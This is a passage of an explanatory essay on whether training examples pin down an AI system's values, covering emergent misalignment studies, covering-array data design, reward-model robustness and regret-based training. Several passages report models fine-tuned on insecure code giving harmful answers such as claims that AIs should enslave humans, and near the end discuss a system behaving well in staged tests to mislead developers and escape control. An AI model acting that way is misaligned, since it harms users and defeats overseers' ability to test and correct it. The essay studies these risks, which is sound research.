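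OpenAI suggests 340 million tokens may be too few, or the documents may need to come earlier in training. Timing is probably not the main reason, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added only in the last 10% of their models' pretraining. OpenAI's results do not directly contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, who used different documents and followed them with some value training. In fact, one of the few chat tests where OpenAI's documents showing good behavior worked better than those showing bad behavior was about blackmail.

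In both studies, documents about bad behaviour sometimes led to better behaviour after further training, possibly because they make it easier for a model to recognise what later training discourages. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's verdicts just by checking which opinions are common in its pretraining text.

### When a bad lesson spreads

Transfer can also be harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, such as malicious advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.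 The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Every training example was a request for code, so the examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". The models partly learned the broad rule, but not when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models generalize from the apparent intention behind the code. The effect also occurred in a model that had only been pretrained beforehand, so it does not require safety training.

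*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) explains why models tend to learn the broad rule. They can learn the narrow one, but the broad rule fits the training data better, is more stable when the model is slightly perturbed, and has more influence on how the model handles pretraining text. Yet experts surveyed before the original result was published failed to predict it. Developers should be careful about relying on a prior to extend a set of examples if specialists cannot foresee how it will do so.

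Someone with access to the original model can predict some of the pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They grouped the prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, so the link for single prompts is probably weaker. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

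Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated two factors that usually change together. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model to misbehave in one of the twelve combinations, and tested it on all of them. Misbehaviour spread easily to other topics but less to other tasks. So a model trained to give bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

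Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language and controlled the pretraining text. Each task had two possible kinds of answer, and they varied how much of the pretraining text used the second kind. They then trained the model to give the first kind on every topic, and after that to give the second kind on one topic. For the hardest task, the spread to other topics rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of second-kind answers in pretraining increased from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. At least in this small model, pretraining affected transfer mainly where the model had not learned the task well.

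Good behaviour spread even more easily in their experiments on ordinary language. Correct examples from almost any of the twelve combinations nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that was largely due to differences in response length, so apparent transfer of values can come from a feature unrelated to values.

### Why successful transfer is not enough

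These experiments show that value concepts often extend well beyond their examples, but they don't show that the examples determined how. The insecure code and the health conversations were each compatible with both a narrow rule and a broad one. In both cases the models leaned towards the broad rule, which the developers wanted for the health conversations but not for the insecure code.

The successes are also less relevant to the backup problem because in each case the model did well by giving the same verdict in the new situation as in the old one. Blackmail is wrong whether or not the model has tools, and cheating is wrong in coding as well as in medicine. If backups matter, the assistant has to change its verdict when the backup is missing. Carrying over what it learned from the 1,000 deletions would lead it to Rule 1.

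The finding that transfer is strongest close to the training data is not reassuring here. A description of a requested deletion without a backup may differ from a training case by only a few words. The two would probably be very close by a measure like Li and colleagues', so we should expect the training verdict to carry over strongly even though the backup is missing.

Pretraining may still supply the missing distinction. A model that has read thousands of complaints about lost files probably represents the fact that backups matter, and training that teaches reasons might lead it to use that fact. But the OpenAI experiment with documents suggests that a model's questionnaire choices may not predict what it does as an agent, so an assistant could explain why backups are important and still delete the files.

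### Is a good prior all that any learner has?

Demanding more than a good prior may seem unfair, because any finite set of examples fits countless rules, and people don't learn values from examples alone either. A new employee who had only seen files deleted when there were backups would probably still hesitate before deleting the only copy of a client's files. We would trust the employee's common sense without asking for proof that the training had identified the right rule.

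This is a good reply to the view that an unidentified concept must be useless, and it also explains why models do as well as they do. But we still need to know whether the prior is right about this particular factor. Outside knowledge can correct an error or make it worse, as in the simulation of home test kits, and calling it a prior does not tell us which it will do.

We have some evidence about the employee, because we know roughly how people with a similar upbringing treat other people's property, and the employee will bear some of the consequences of a mistake. Evidence about language models is thinner and more mixed. The same comparisons led to different values with Llama than with Gemma, so there is no single prior to trust. Kutasov and colleagues blame blackmail on a pretraining prior, which came from the same kind of text as the knowledge that backups matter.

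### What a proper test would need

To test whether pretraining fills a gap, researchers would need to take a factor they know is missing from the value examples and vary it in evaluation cases where they know the right answer. Askin and colleagues come close, since they know exactly which combinations each model's fine-tuning left out. But in their ordinary-language experiments, good behaviour is right in every combination, and in their artificial language neither kind of answer is really correct.

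The deletion example would make a suitable test. Researchers could train a model on judged deletions that all had backups, and check that none of its other value examples mentions a missing backup. They would then test it on pairs of cases that differ only in whether a backup exists, and on pairs that differ only in something irrelevant that was also constant in training, such as the date format. The table shows how different models would judge a requested deletion, assuming people have agreed in advance that Rule 2 is right.

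| Model | No backup | New date format |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right rule | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Carries every verdict over | acceptable | acceptable |
| Rejects anything unfamiliar | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Without the date format, a model that merely rejects anything unfamiliar would pass. Refusals rose in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, which suggests this concern is realistic.

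Testing the same model before the value training would show whether it already drew the distinction, and whether the 1,000 deletions strengthened or weakened it. To confirm that the distinction came from pretraining, researchers could remove text about lost files from the pretraining data and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did something similar with text about AI, which took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each model. Researchers should also have the assistant carry out or refuse real deletions on a test machine, because its answers to questions may not match its actions.

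We could place some trust in a model that passed when backups are the factor that matters, but it might still fail on another factor that was constant in its examples, such as whether anyone else was using the files. Testing many such factors would give a rough estimate of how often the prior is right, but only for factors that somebody thought to vary.

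## How can examples be collected so that known factors vary?

Once a developer knows that backups matter, they can collect judgements about deleting files that have no backup. This is easy for one factor but harder for a long list, because combinations of factors need to vary too. Suppose the developer has listed 20 yes-or-no factors that might matter, including whether the user asked for the deletion, whether a backup exists and whether anyone else is using the files.

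### Random labellers and random cases

Developers often let users write their own prompts and then judge the responses, so medical experts, for example, may judge mostly medical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as a controlled experiment in which the developer assembles a pool of prompts and responses and randomly assigns them to a representative group of people. Random assignment secures exchangeability by breaking any link between who is judging and what they see.

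Random allocation doesn't add anything to the pool, though. If all 1,000 deletions have backups, every labeller will still see only deletions with backups, however they are shuffled. A randomised medical trial also ensures positivity, because the researchers randomise the treatment itself.

To get the same benefit, the developer has to randomise the factors. For each new case, they toss a coin for each of the 20 factors and then write or stage a deletion that fits the results. Every combination has the same non-zero probability, so positivity holds strictly for the listed factors. A sample of 1,000 such cases contains at most 0.1% of all the combinations, but it covers smaller groups of factors well. Any three particular values occur together in about 125 cases, and any five in about 31. There are nearly 500,000 ways to choose five factors and a value for each, and the sample will almost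 certainly contain all of them.

A full factorial design includes every combination of factor values, which for 20 binary factors means $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 cases. Enough judgements of each case would determine any rule based on those factors, however they interact. But at one minute per judgement, judging each case once would take about 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work for one person.

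### Every pair in eight cases

Even 1,000 different cases can be too many, for instance if the developer has to set up a real machine for each one. With a covering array, the developer needs very few. It is a table with a row for each case and a column for each factor. In an array of strength 2, any two columns contain all four pairs of values, and in an array of strength 3, any three columns contain all eight triples.

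Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for pairs. To cover every pair of values of $k$ yes-or-no factors, the smallest possible number of rows is the least $n$ for which

$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2 \rceil} \ge k.$$

Seven rows are enough for $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ factors and eight rows for $\binom{7}{4} = 35$. The 20 factors therefore need only eight cases, and the developer could add 15 more factors to the list without needing a ninth. The construction is simple:

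1. Write 0 for every factor in the first row.
2. For each factor, choose four of the other seven rows and write 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Choose a different set of four rows for each factor.

This works because any two factors take every pair of values. The first row gives (0, 0). The two factors have different sets of four rows, so each set includes a row that the other lacks, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two sets of four rows out of seven must also share at least one row, which gives (1, 1). *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) provides code for the mathematics software SageMath that builds such an array for a given number of factors.

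### What the eight cases miss

Now suppose the correct rule is that a requested deletion is acceptable unless there is no backup and other people are using the files. This rule depends on three factors, and the other 17 don't matter. The table shows how the three factors might vary in the eight cases.

| Case | User asked | No backup | Others use the files | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
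| 1 | no | no | no | unacceptable |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | acceptable |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | acceptable |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | acceptable |
| 5 | yes | no | no | acceptable |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | unacceptable |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | unacceptable |
| 8 | no | yes | no | unacceptable |

Every pair of values occurs, but no case combines a request, a missing backup and other users. Rule 1, "acceptable if the user asked", gives the wrong verdict for that combination, yet it fits all eight observed verdicts. It can look right because people accepted a requested deletion without a backup (case 2) and requested deletions of files that others were using (cases 3 and 4). The two-worlds proof applies to this combination as it does to a factor that never varied.

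This example is not unusual. Rodriguez-Tello and Torres-Jimenez report in *Memetic Algorithms for Constructing Binary Covering Arrays of Strength Three* that eight cases can cover every triple of values for at most four factors. Any five of the 20 factors must therefore include a group of three with a missing triple, so at least a tenth of the 1,140 groups of three have such a gap. The best design known when they wrote covers every triple for 20 factors in 18 cases. Ten extra cases would therefore reveal this exception, though an exception that depends on four factors could still go unnoticed.

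### Enough cases to fit a rule

Even if the factors don't interact, eight cases are too few to learn the rule. An additive score for 20 factors has 21 unknown numbers, which are a constant and one effect per factor. The developer learns only eight scores from the eight cases, however many people judge them, so many different additive rules fit.

Fractional factorial designs use more cases and choose them for balance. With three factors $A$, $B$ and $C$, such a design might use the four combinations that contain an even number of 1s: 000, 011, 101 and 110. For any two factors, each pair of values occurs exactly once. To estimate the effect of $A$, the developer subtracts the average score of the two cases with $A = 0$ from the average of the two with $A = 1$. This is correct if the factors don't interact. But in these four cases $A$ is 1 exactly when $B$ and $C$ differ, so an interaction between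 $B$ and $C$ would look like an effect of $A$.

For 20 factors, a design needs 24 cases for every pair of values to occur equally often, and 40 for every triple to do so. Lawrence and colleagues call these balanced designs orthogonal arrays.

| Design for 20 factors | Cases | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair occurs | 8 | No pair of values is missing |
| Every triple occurs | 18 | No triple of values is missing |
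| Every pair occurs equally often | 24 | Each factor's effect, if factors don't interact |
| Every triple occurs equally often | 40 | Each factor's average effect, even if pairs of factors interact |
| Full factorial | 1,048,576 | Any rule based on the 20 factors |

The last three guarantees depend on enough people judging each case to estimate its score. If 25 people judged each of the 40 cases, that would be 1,000 judgements, as many as in the original dataset. Forty cases would still be too few to estimate every interaction. There are 190 pairs of factors, so estimating all their interactions together with the 21 other numbers would take at least 211 cases.

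### Pairs that differ in one factor

Developers can also edit the examples they already have. They might take a deletion that people have already judged, change the description so that no backup exists, keep everything else the same and ask people to judge both versions. In the earlier formula for the score difference between deleting the files and leaving them alone, $d = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma B + \delta AB$, the edited cases have $B = 0$, so they determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The original cases then determine $\gamma$ and $\delta$.

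An edit must change only one factor for that factor's effect to be clear. In the earlier experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed tools and instructions together, so the effect of each is unclear. Even a single-factor edit measures the effect only in one case. One deletion plus 20 edited versions, each with a single change, would be enough to fit an additive rule. But no case would combine two changes, so the developer should edit many different deletions.

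Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automate a version of this for reward models. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should decide how good an answer is, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. The better version counts as the winner.
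3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so differences such as length should not affect the score.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original comparisons.

For a tie, training minimises $-\tfrac{1}{2}[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

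The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training | Average | Safety | Reasoning | Difficult chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 79.1% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 58.9% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 65.8% |

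Crome improved most on safety but did worse than RRM on difficult chats. Another test altered the comparisons in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. A Crome model that compares two answers directly did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. Every version with some kind of tie pair did better than the version with only edited pairs.

These results show that edited pairs can make a reward model less sensitive to irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues did not test a relevant factor that had been constant in the original data. Their labels also come from the instruction to make an answer better or worse, not from new human judgements. If the language model listed backups as important, the method would teach the reward model that they are. Otherwise, the reward model would still not learn whether backups matter. The language model's list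 is a form of outside knowledge, with the risks described earlier. Where people may disagree about a factor, the developer needs them to judge the edited cases.

### Choosing the next question

If judgements are expensive, the developer can choose the cases that best distinguish the rules still in play. Let $w_i$ be the probability that rule $i$ is correct, given everything known so far, and let $p_i(z)$ be the probability that a labeller would accept case $z$ if it were. The expected information from one judgement is

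$$I(z) = h\Big(\sum_i w_i\, p_i(z)\Big) - \sum_i w_i\, h\big(p_i(z)\big), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the labeller's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which rule was correct. The difference is how much we can learn about the rule from the answer.

Suppose Rules 1 and 2 are equally likely, and labellers follow the correct rule 90% of the time. For a requested deletion with a backup, both rules predict 90% acceptance, so a judgement gives no information about which rule is correct. Without a backup, Rule 1 predicts 90% acceptance and Rule 2 predicts 10%, so one judgement gives about 0.53 bits. If the labeller accepts the deletion, the odds in favour of Rule 1 rise from 1:1 to 9:1. If three independent labellers all accept it, the odds rise to 729:1.

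A simpler approach is to ask about the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, but this can waste judgements. If both rules predict that people will split evenly on a case, the answer is as uncertain as possible but won't show which rule is right. Pukdee and colleagues find that a score is easier to learn when the compared responses are further apart in quality, which is another reason not to collect only comparisons between responses of similar quality.

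Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend combining three methods: asking about cases where the model is unsure, generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, and collecting people's reasons along with their choices. They offer this as a direction for research and do not test it.

If every available case has a backup, the developer has no useful question to choose and has to write new cases or edit old ones. The formula also compares only the rules that someone has included. If all of those rules ignore backups, a question about backups appears worthless. The developer can avoid this by working from a list of factors and including at least one rule that uses each.

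### Training where the agent could do better

For agents, the counterpart of choosing the next question is choosing the next training environment. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there. Even if a few levels have the coin elsewhere, an agent that ignores it loses little reward on average, so training may not correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to make such levels more common by looking for those with high regret. An agent's regret in a level $\theta$ is the best achievable expected reward minus the agent's own:

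$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $V$ is the expected reward. An adversary repeatedly selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a mouse has to find cheese that is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of reward on average, so ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce it. But its regret can be close to 1 in the other 1% of levels, so the adversary will select those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have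 chosen.

Selecting the levels with the lowest reward fails because the agent gets the least reward in unsolvable mazes. When the researchers tried it, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no agent could do better.

They tested the idea in three simulated mazes similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce. In each maze, they varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behaviour. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based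 methods worked with a share of 1% in the corner maze. The best one kept a collection of high-regret levels and edited them to make similar ones. It did well in all three mazes at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

That result used the exact regret, which the researchers could calculate by solving each maze. In most real tasks, they would have to estimate it, for example by subtracting the agent's current reward from the highest it has earned in that level. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate makes its regret look small. With the estimate, the best method did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. Regret-based training also took about twice as long, for example 80 minutes instead of 40 on one Nvidia A100 chip.

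When the share of such levels was zero, the regret-based methods failed too, because they had none to select. The edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. When the researchers also let the edits move the cheese, the method worked even at zero. Searching for regret therefore amplifies rare cases, but absent cases need another source, which here was an editing program that someone had designed to vary the previously constant factor.

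The method also requires a correct reward in the new levels, and a developer doesn't have one for deletions without backups. If a reward model has learned Rule 1, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file on request has zero regret under that model's scores, so the adversary is unlikely to select the case. People therefore need to judge some deletions without backups before the method is used.

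### Difficult combinations and imagined cases

Some combinations of factor values are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and succinct, since completeness often requires elaboration. A language model asked to write such an answer may leave something out. If a combination cannot occur in the target either, the design can omit it. But each row of the eight-case array contains 190 pairs of values, so deleting the row with the impossible combination could also remove pairs that occur in no other row. The developer instead needs to construct an array that excludes the combination and still covers the other pairs.

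Edits can also change more than the developer intends. Srivastava and colleagues note that a clearer answer may also have a different length, which is one reason they add tie pairs. They warn that paraphrasing, which should preserve an answer's content, can accidentally change it. In the deletion example, adding "there is no backup" to a description that never mentioned backups changes the situation and also makes the labeller think about backups. It would be better to state in both versions whether a backup exists.

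Even then, people may judge a described case differently from a real one. A short description draws attention to the missing backup, while in a real log it may be one line among hundreds. Labellers might also worry less about losing imaginary files. A selection diagram would represent either difference as a selection node pointing at the judgement, with described cases as the source and real ones as the target.

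To check for this, the developer could turn off the snapshots on a few test machines, let the assistant delete files there and ask people to judge the actual logs. With a small covering array, eight machines are enough to include every pair of factor values. If people's judgments match those made from written descriptions of the same cases, the developer has some reason to rely on descriptions, which take much less work to produce, for the remaining combinations.

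## Can any way of collecting data guarantee coverage?

A covering array handles only the factors the developer has listed. Whether some way of collecting judgements could leave no gaps at all depends on how many rules could be correct and on which cases the source can produce.

### When enough data settles the rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a positive result for a simple setting. Every case has a correct yes-or-no verdict, the judgements contain no errors, and the correct rule is one of a finite list of $M$ candidates. If the source gives every possible case a positive probability, some finite number of judged cases is enough to find the correct rule with, say, 95% probability, and the same number works whichever candidate is correct.

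The proof looks at pairs of rules. Two different rules disagree on at least one case, and the source produces such cases with some positive probability. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest of these probabilities over all pairs. The chance that $n$ cases fail to separate some pair is then at most

$$M(M-1)(1-\alpha)^n,$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Once the sample contains a disagreement for every pair, only the correct rule still fits.

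In the deletion example, two yes-or-no factors allow 16 rules. If requested deletions without a backup made up 0.1% of the source and every other combination were more common, $\alpha$ would be 0.001, and about 8,500 cases would lower the limit to 5%. In the original source $\alpha$ is zero, so collecting more cases never lowers the limit.

Because the learner ends up with the correct rule, the result holds for any target population. The proof also requires less than full positivity. For any two candidate rules, the source only has to be able to produce a case on which they disagree. If the developer could justify a list of candidates on which no rule depended on backups, deletions with backups would suffice, because the list would already rule out any difference that deletions without backups could reveal.

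Coverage is harder to guarantee when the list of possible cases is infinite. Suppose the cases are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the candidates are "every case is acceptable" and, for each number $i$, "every case is acceptable except case $i$". The probabilities of the cases add up to 1, so they shrink towards zero. Whatever the sample size, some exceptions are so rare that the sample will probably miss them. A learner that starts with "every case is acceptable" is right immediately if there is no exception, but no finite sample can confirm it.

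Yang and colleagues show that this is typical. Suppose the candidate rules can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and every possible case is eventually judged. A learner that always picks the first rule on the list that fits the cases judged so far will eventually settle on the correct one, though the developer may never be able to tell when that has happened.

### Why no fixed amount of data works for every gap

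Developers rarely control which cases stay hidden from them, so Yang and colleagues ask whether some amount of data is enough no matter how the possible cases are split into seen and unseen. They prove that no amount is enough when there are three or more candidate rules and infinitely many possible cases.

The proof uses any three of the rules. Each gives a verdict of yes or no, so at least two of the three agree on any given case. There are only three pairs and infinitely many cases, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many of them. However many judgements the developer asks for, all of them could come from cases on which that pair agrees. The learner then receives the same data whichever of the two rules is correct, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them.

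The last step is the two-worlds argument from earlier. The theorem extends that argument to any list of three or more rules, however sensible. The argument doesn't apply to a list of two rules if they agree on only finitely many cases, as a rule and its exact opposite do. Rules 1 and 2 agree on every deletion with a backup, so the argument does apply to them.

Allowing some error does not make the guarantee possible, for the reason given with the two-worlds proof, and neither does variety in the source. For any three or more candidates, Yang and colleagues construct a source with infinitely many different cases, yet at every sample size, every learner fails on some candidate at least half the time. Similarly, a source of deletions could include endless different users, folders and file names, and still have a backup every time.

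Even if we consider only simple rules, with finitely many below any given level of complexity, the amount of data needed for each level depends on the order in which cases become available. Yang and colleagues prove that if the list of rules is infinite, then for any rate chosen in advance, some order makes this amount grow faster as complexity increases.

### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems show that some division into seen and unseen cases is bad, but the developer's actual division could still be good. Guarantees are possible once we fix the division and know something that connects the seen cases to the unseen ones.

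Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 example from Thomas Chen and colleagues about rules that a machine with $q$ internal states can apply by reading a string of symbols from left to right. A rule's verdicts on all strings of up to $2q-2$ symbols determine its verdicts on every longer string, because a machine with so few states cannot treat long strings in an entirely new way. With five states and two symbols, 510 short strings are enough. Nobody has established a comparable limit on how people's judgements can change when a backup disappears.

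Correcting the learner after every mistake allows a different kind of guarantee, a limit on the total number of mistakes. The learner can follow the majority of the rules that still fit, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With $M$ candidate rules, it makes at most $\log_2 M$ mistakes, or four for the 16 deletion rules, regardless of the order in which the cases arrive. Yang and colleagues obtain the same limit from a 1988 theorem by Nick Littlestone. Four mistakes may be acceptable when learning to sort email, but they do serious harm if each one destroys the only copy of a company's records.

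### When optimisation chooses the cases

A division chosen to defeat the learner is a realistic concern, because an agent trained on a learned reward can do something similar, as the spinning robot arm did.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematically when a reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret. A one-step version shows the main idea. Let $r(a)$ be the true reward of option $a$, between 0 and 1, let $\hat r(a)$ be the learned reward, and let $D(a)$ be the option's probability in the data. The average error is $\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,|\hat r(a) - r(a)|$. If the agent picks $\hat a$, the option with the highest learned reward, and the best option is $a^*$, then

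$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; |\hat r(a^*) - r(a^*)| + |\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min_a D(a)}.$$

Positivity therefore gives a guarantee, but its strength depends on how common the rarest option is. With ten equally common options, an average error of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.1. With 10,000 equally common options, the same average error doesn't limit the regret at all. The reward model could be exactly right about 9,999 of them and score the worst one slightly above 1. The agent would then choose the worst option, even though the average error would be only about 0.0001.

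Changing the data distribution doesn't solve this. If there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ terrible options, at least one has a probability below $\varepsilon$, whatever distribution the developer uses. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the guarantee would require an average error below $10^{-470}$ and offers no practical protection.

Fluri and colleagues prove both a guarantee and negative results for agents that make a sequence of decisions. The guarantee holds when the environment is fixed and the data give every combination of state and action a positive probability. The permitted error shrinks as the smallest of these probabilities does. The negative results show that, in the worst case, a reward model with a low average error can be harmful, but not that training is likely to produce such a model.

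Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, but Fluri and colleagues show that the mismatch can persist. A common penalty leads to a policy of the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original model gives a certain terrible response once in a million times. The reward model scores that response 3 instead of 0 and scores everything else correctly, between 0 and 1. Its average error on the original model's responses is 0.000003, yet the new policy gives the terrible response more than 99% of the time.

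Optimisation has then turned a one-in-a-million case into nearly the whole target population. The developer can collect judgements on the new policy's responses and retrain, which would probably correct this error. But the next policy will produce a different population, and nobody knows which cases will be common in it until that policy has been trained.

### Dates after training

No dataset can include judgements that people make after data collection ends. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman based a puzzle on this kind of gap. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but emeralds first examined after that date would be green under one description and blue under the other.

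A value concept can have the same structure, as in the rule "follow Rule 1 until the end of 2030 and Rule 2 afterwards". Every judgement made before 2031 that fits Rule 1 also fits this rule, whether or not the data include backups.

Goodman argued that such a rule seems needlessly complicated only because of the vocabulary we use. "Bleen" is the counterpart of "grue" with blue and green exchanged. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", which also mentions the date. Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have a long record of using it in predictions, a property he called entrenchment. In machine learning terms, this preference is an inductive bias, possibly an excellent one, that does not come from the observations of emeralds.

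In practice, dates mostly affect value judgements through other things that change over time. For example, a new law might require companies to keep records they used to delete. The developer can vary this legal duty in written examples now. If the date matters only through factors varied in this way, the lack of variation in the date itself does no harm. Writing a future date into an example is less useful, because the people judging it still live in the present. If their standards change over the next ten years, today's judgements cannot show how.

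### Real stakes and staged ones

Some cases are possible to produce but too dangerous to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with AI systems that could escape human control, and he uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an attempt to escape would have a real chance of success. Developers could find out directly what a system does in such a situation only by putting it in one, and if it then tried to escape, they might not get another chance. They therefore have to train and test on safe inputs, so the danger never varies in their data.

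Deletions present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A developer can let an assistant delete the only copy of a worthless file, or stage the loss of a valuable file while keeping a hidden backup. But nobody would permanently destroy something valuable just to collect a judgement about it. The data can therefore vary both a file's value and whether its loss is permanent, yet include no case where a valuable file is permanently lost.

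Staging is a good substitute if nothing relevant depends on whether a case is real. Carlsmith sees a particular reason to doubt this with advanced systems: a system might behave well on safe inputs to mislead its developers about what it will do on dangerous ones. Its behaviour would then depend on whether a case is real, which no test can vary. Any number of good results in staged cases would be consistent with both this system and an honest one. This goes beyond the problem of learning a value concept, since such a system might already know which actions people find acceptable.

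Carlsmith also lists data that nobody can collect yet, such as how a system would behave if it became much more intelligent or if someone had really cured cancer. Developers can describe some of these situations in text, but they can't fake every detail. For example, they can write a prompt claiming that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to codebreakers, but they can't include the factors until someone finds them, and a capable system could check whether any factors it was given were correct. For tasks that take months, a developer may be able to collect a few examples but not enough for training.

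Also, fewer tests are safe to run as systems become more capable. A system with strong enough hacking skills might be dangerous to run under most available security measures, so a test that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

### A factor held constant for safety

Developers sometimes hold a factor constant on purpose. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company adopted this policy after a series of incidents. A model can reach the internet once employees start using it for their work, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

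OpenAI presents the policy as a way to contain its models. A natural inference is that it also creates a positivity problem, because models have live internet access in use but not in training. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, since a model can practise on saved or simulated websites, and its value examples may include conversations about the real internet. Saved pages are enough if the right action depends only on what a page contains, but they may not be if it depends on whether someone outside the company will receive a message or lose money.

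The policy may still be the right choice, since a model that misuses live access in training can harm people outside the company. In that case, making training safer reduces coverage for later use.

### Factors that nobody has listed

Random sampling from real use has an advantage over any design because it covers factors nobody has thought of, provided they vary. A random sample of real deletions will include different languages, operating systems and times of day without anyone having planned it, while examples written from a template may hold these constant. Combining a random sample of real cases with examples designed to vary the listed factors therefore makes sense.

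This combination still misses any factor that is not on the list and has never varied in real use. Before synchronised folders were common, deleting a file on one computer usually did not remove it from others. A developer collecting examples then would have had little reason to list synchronisation as a factor, and samples from real use would not have revealed it. With synchronised folders, one deletion can remove a file from every device its owner has.

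### Do only relevant factors matter?

Requiring data to cover every factor may seem too demanding, since scientists and people in everyday life generalise successfully without it. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. He also points out that engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. He adds that an AI system has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and he repeats this point in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*.

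This correctly describes what positivity requires, but the developer still needs a reason from outside the judgements to believe that a missing factor is irrelevant.

Someone who has only ever boiled water in their own kettle at sea level has never varied the kettle's owner or the altitude. The owner doesn't affect the boiling point, but altitude does, and at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90°C instead of 100°C. The person can't tell from their own measurements which factor matters. We know because other people have varied both, and because physics explains the effect of pressure.

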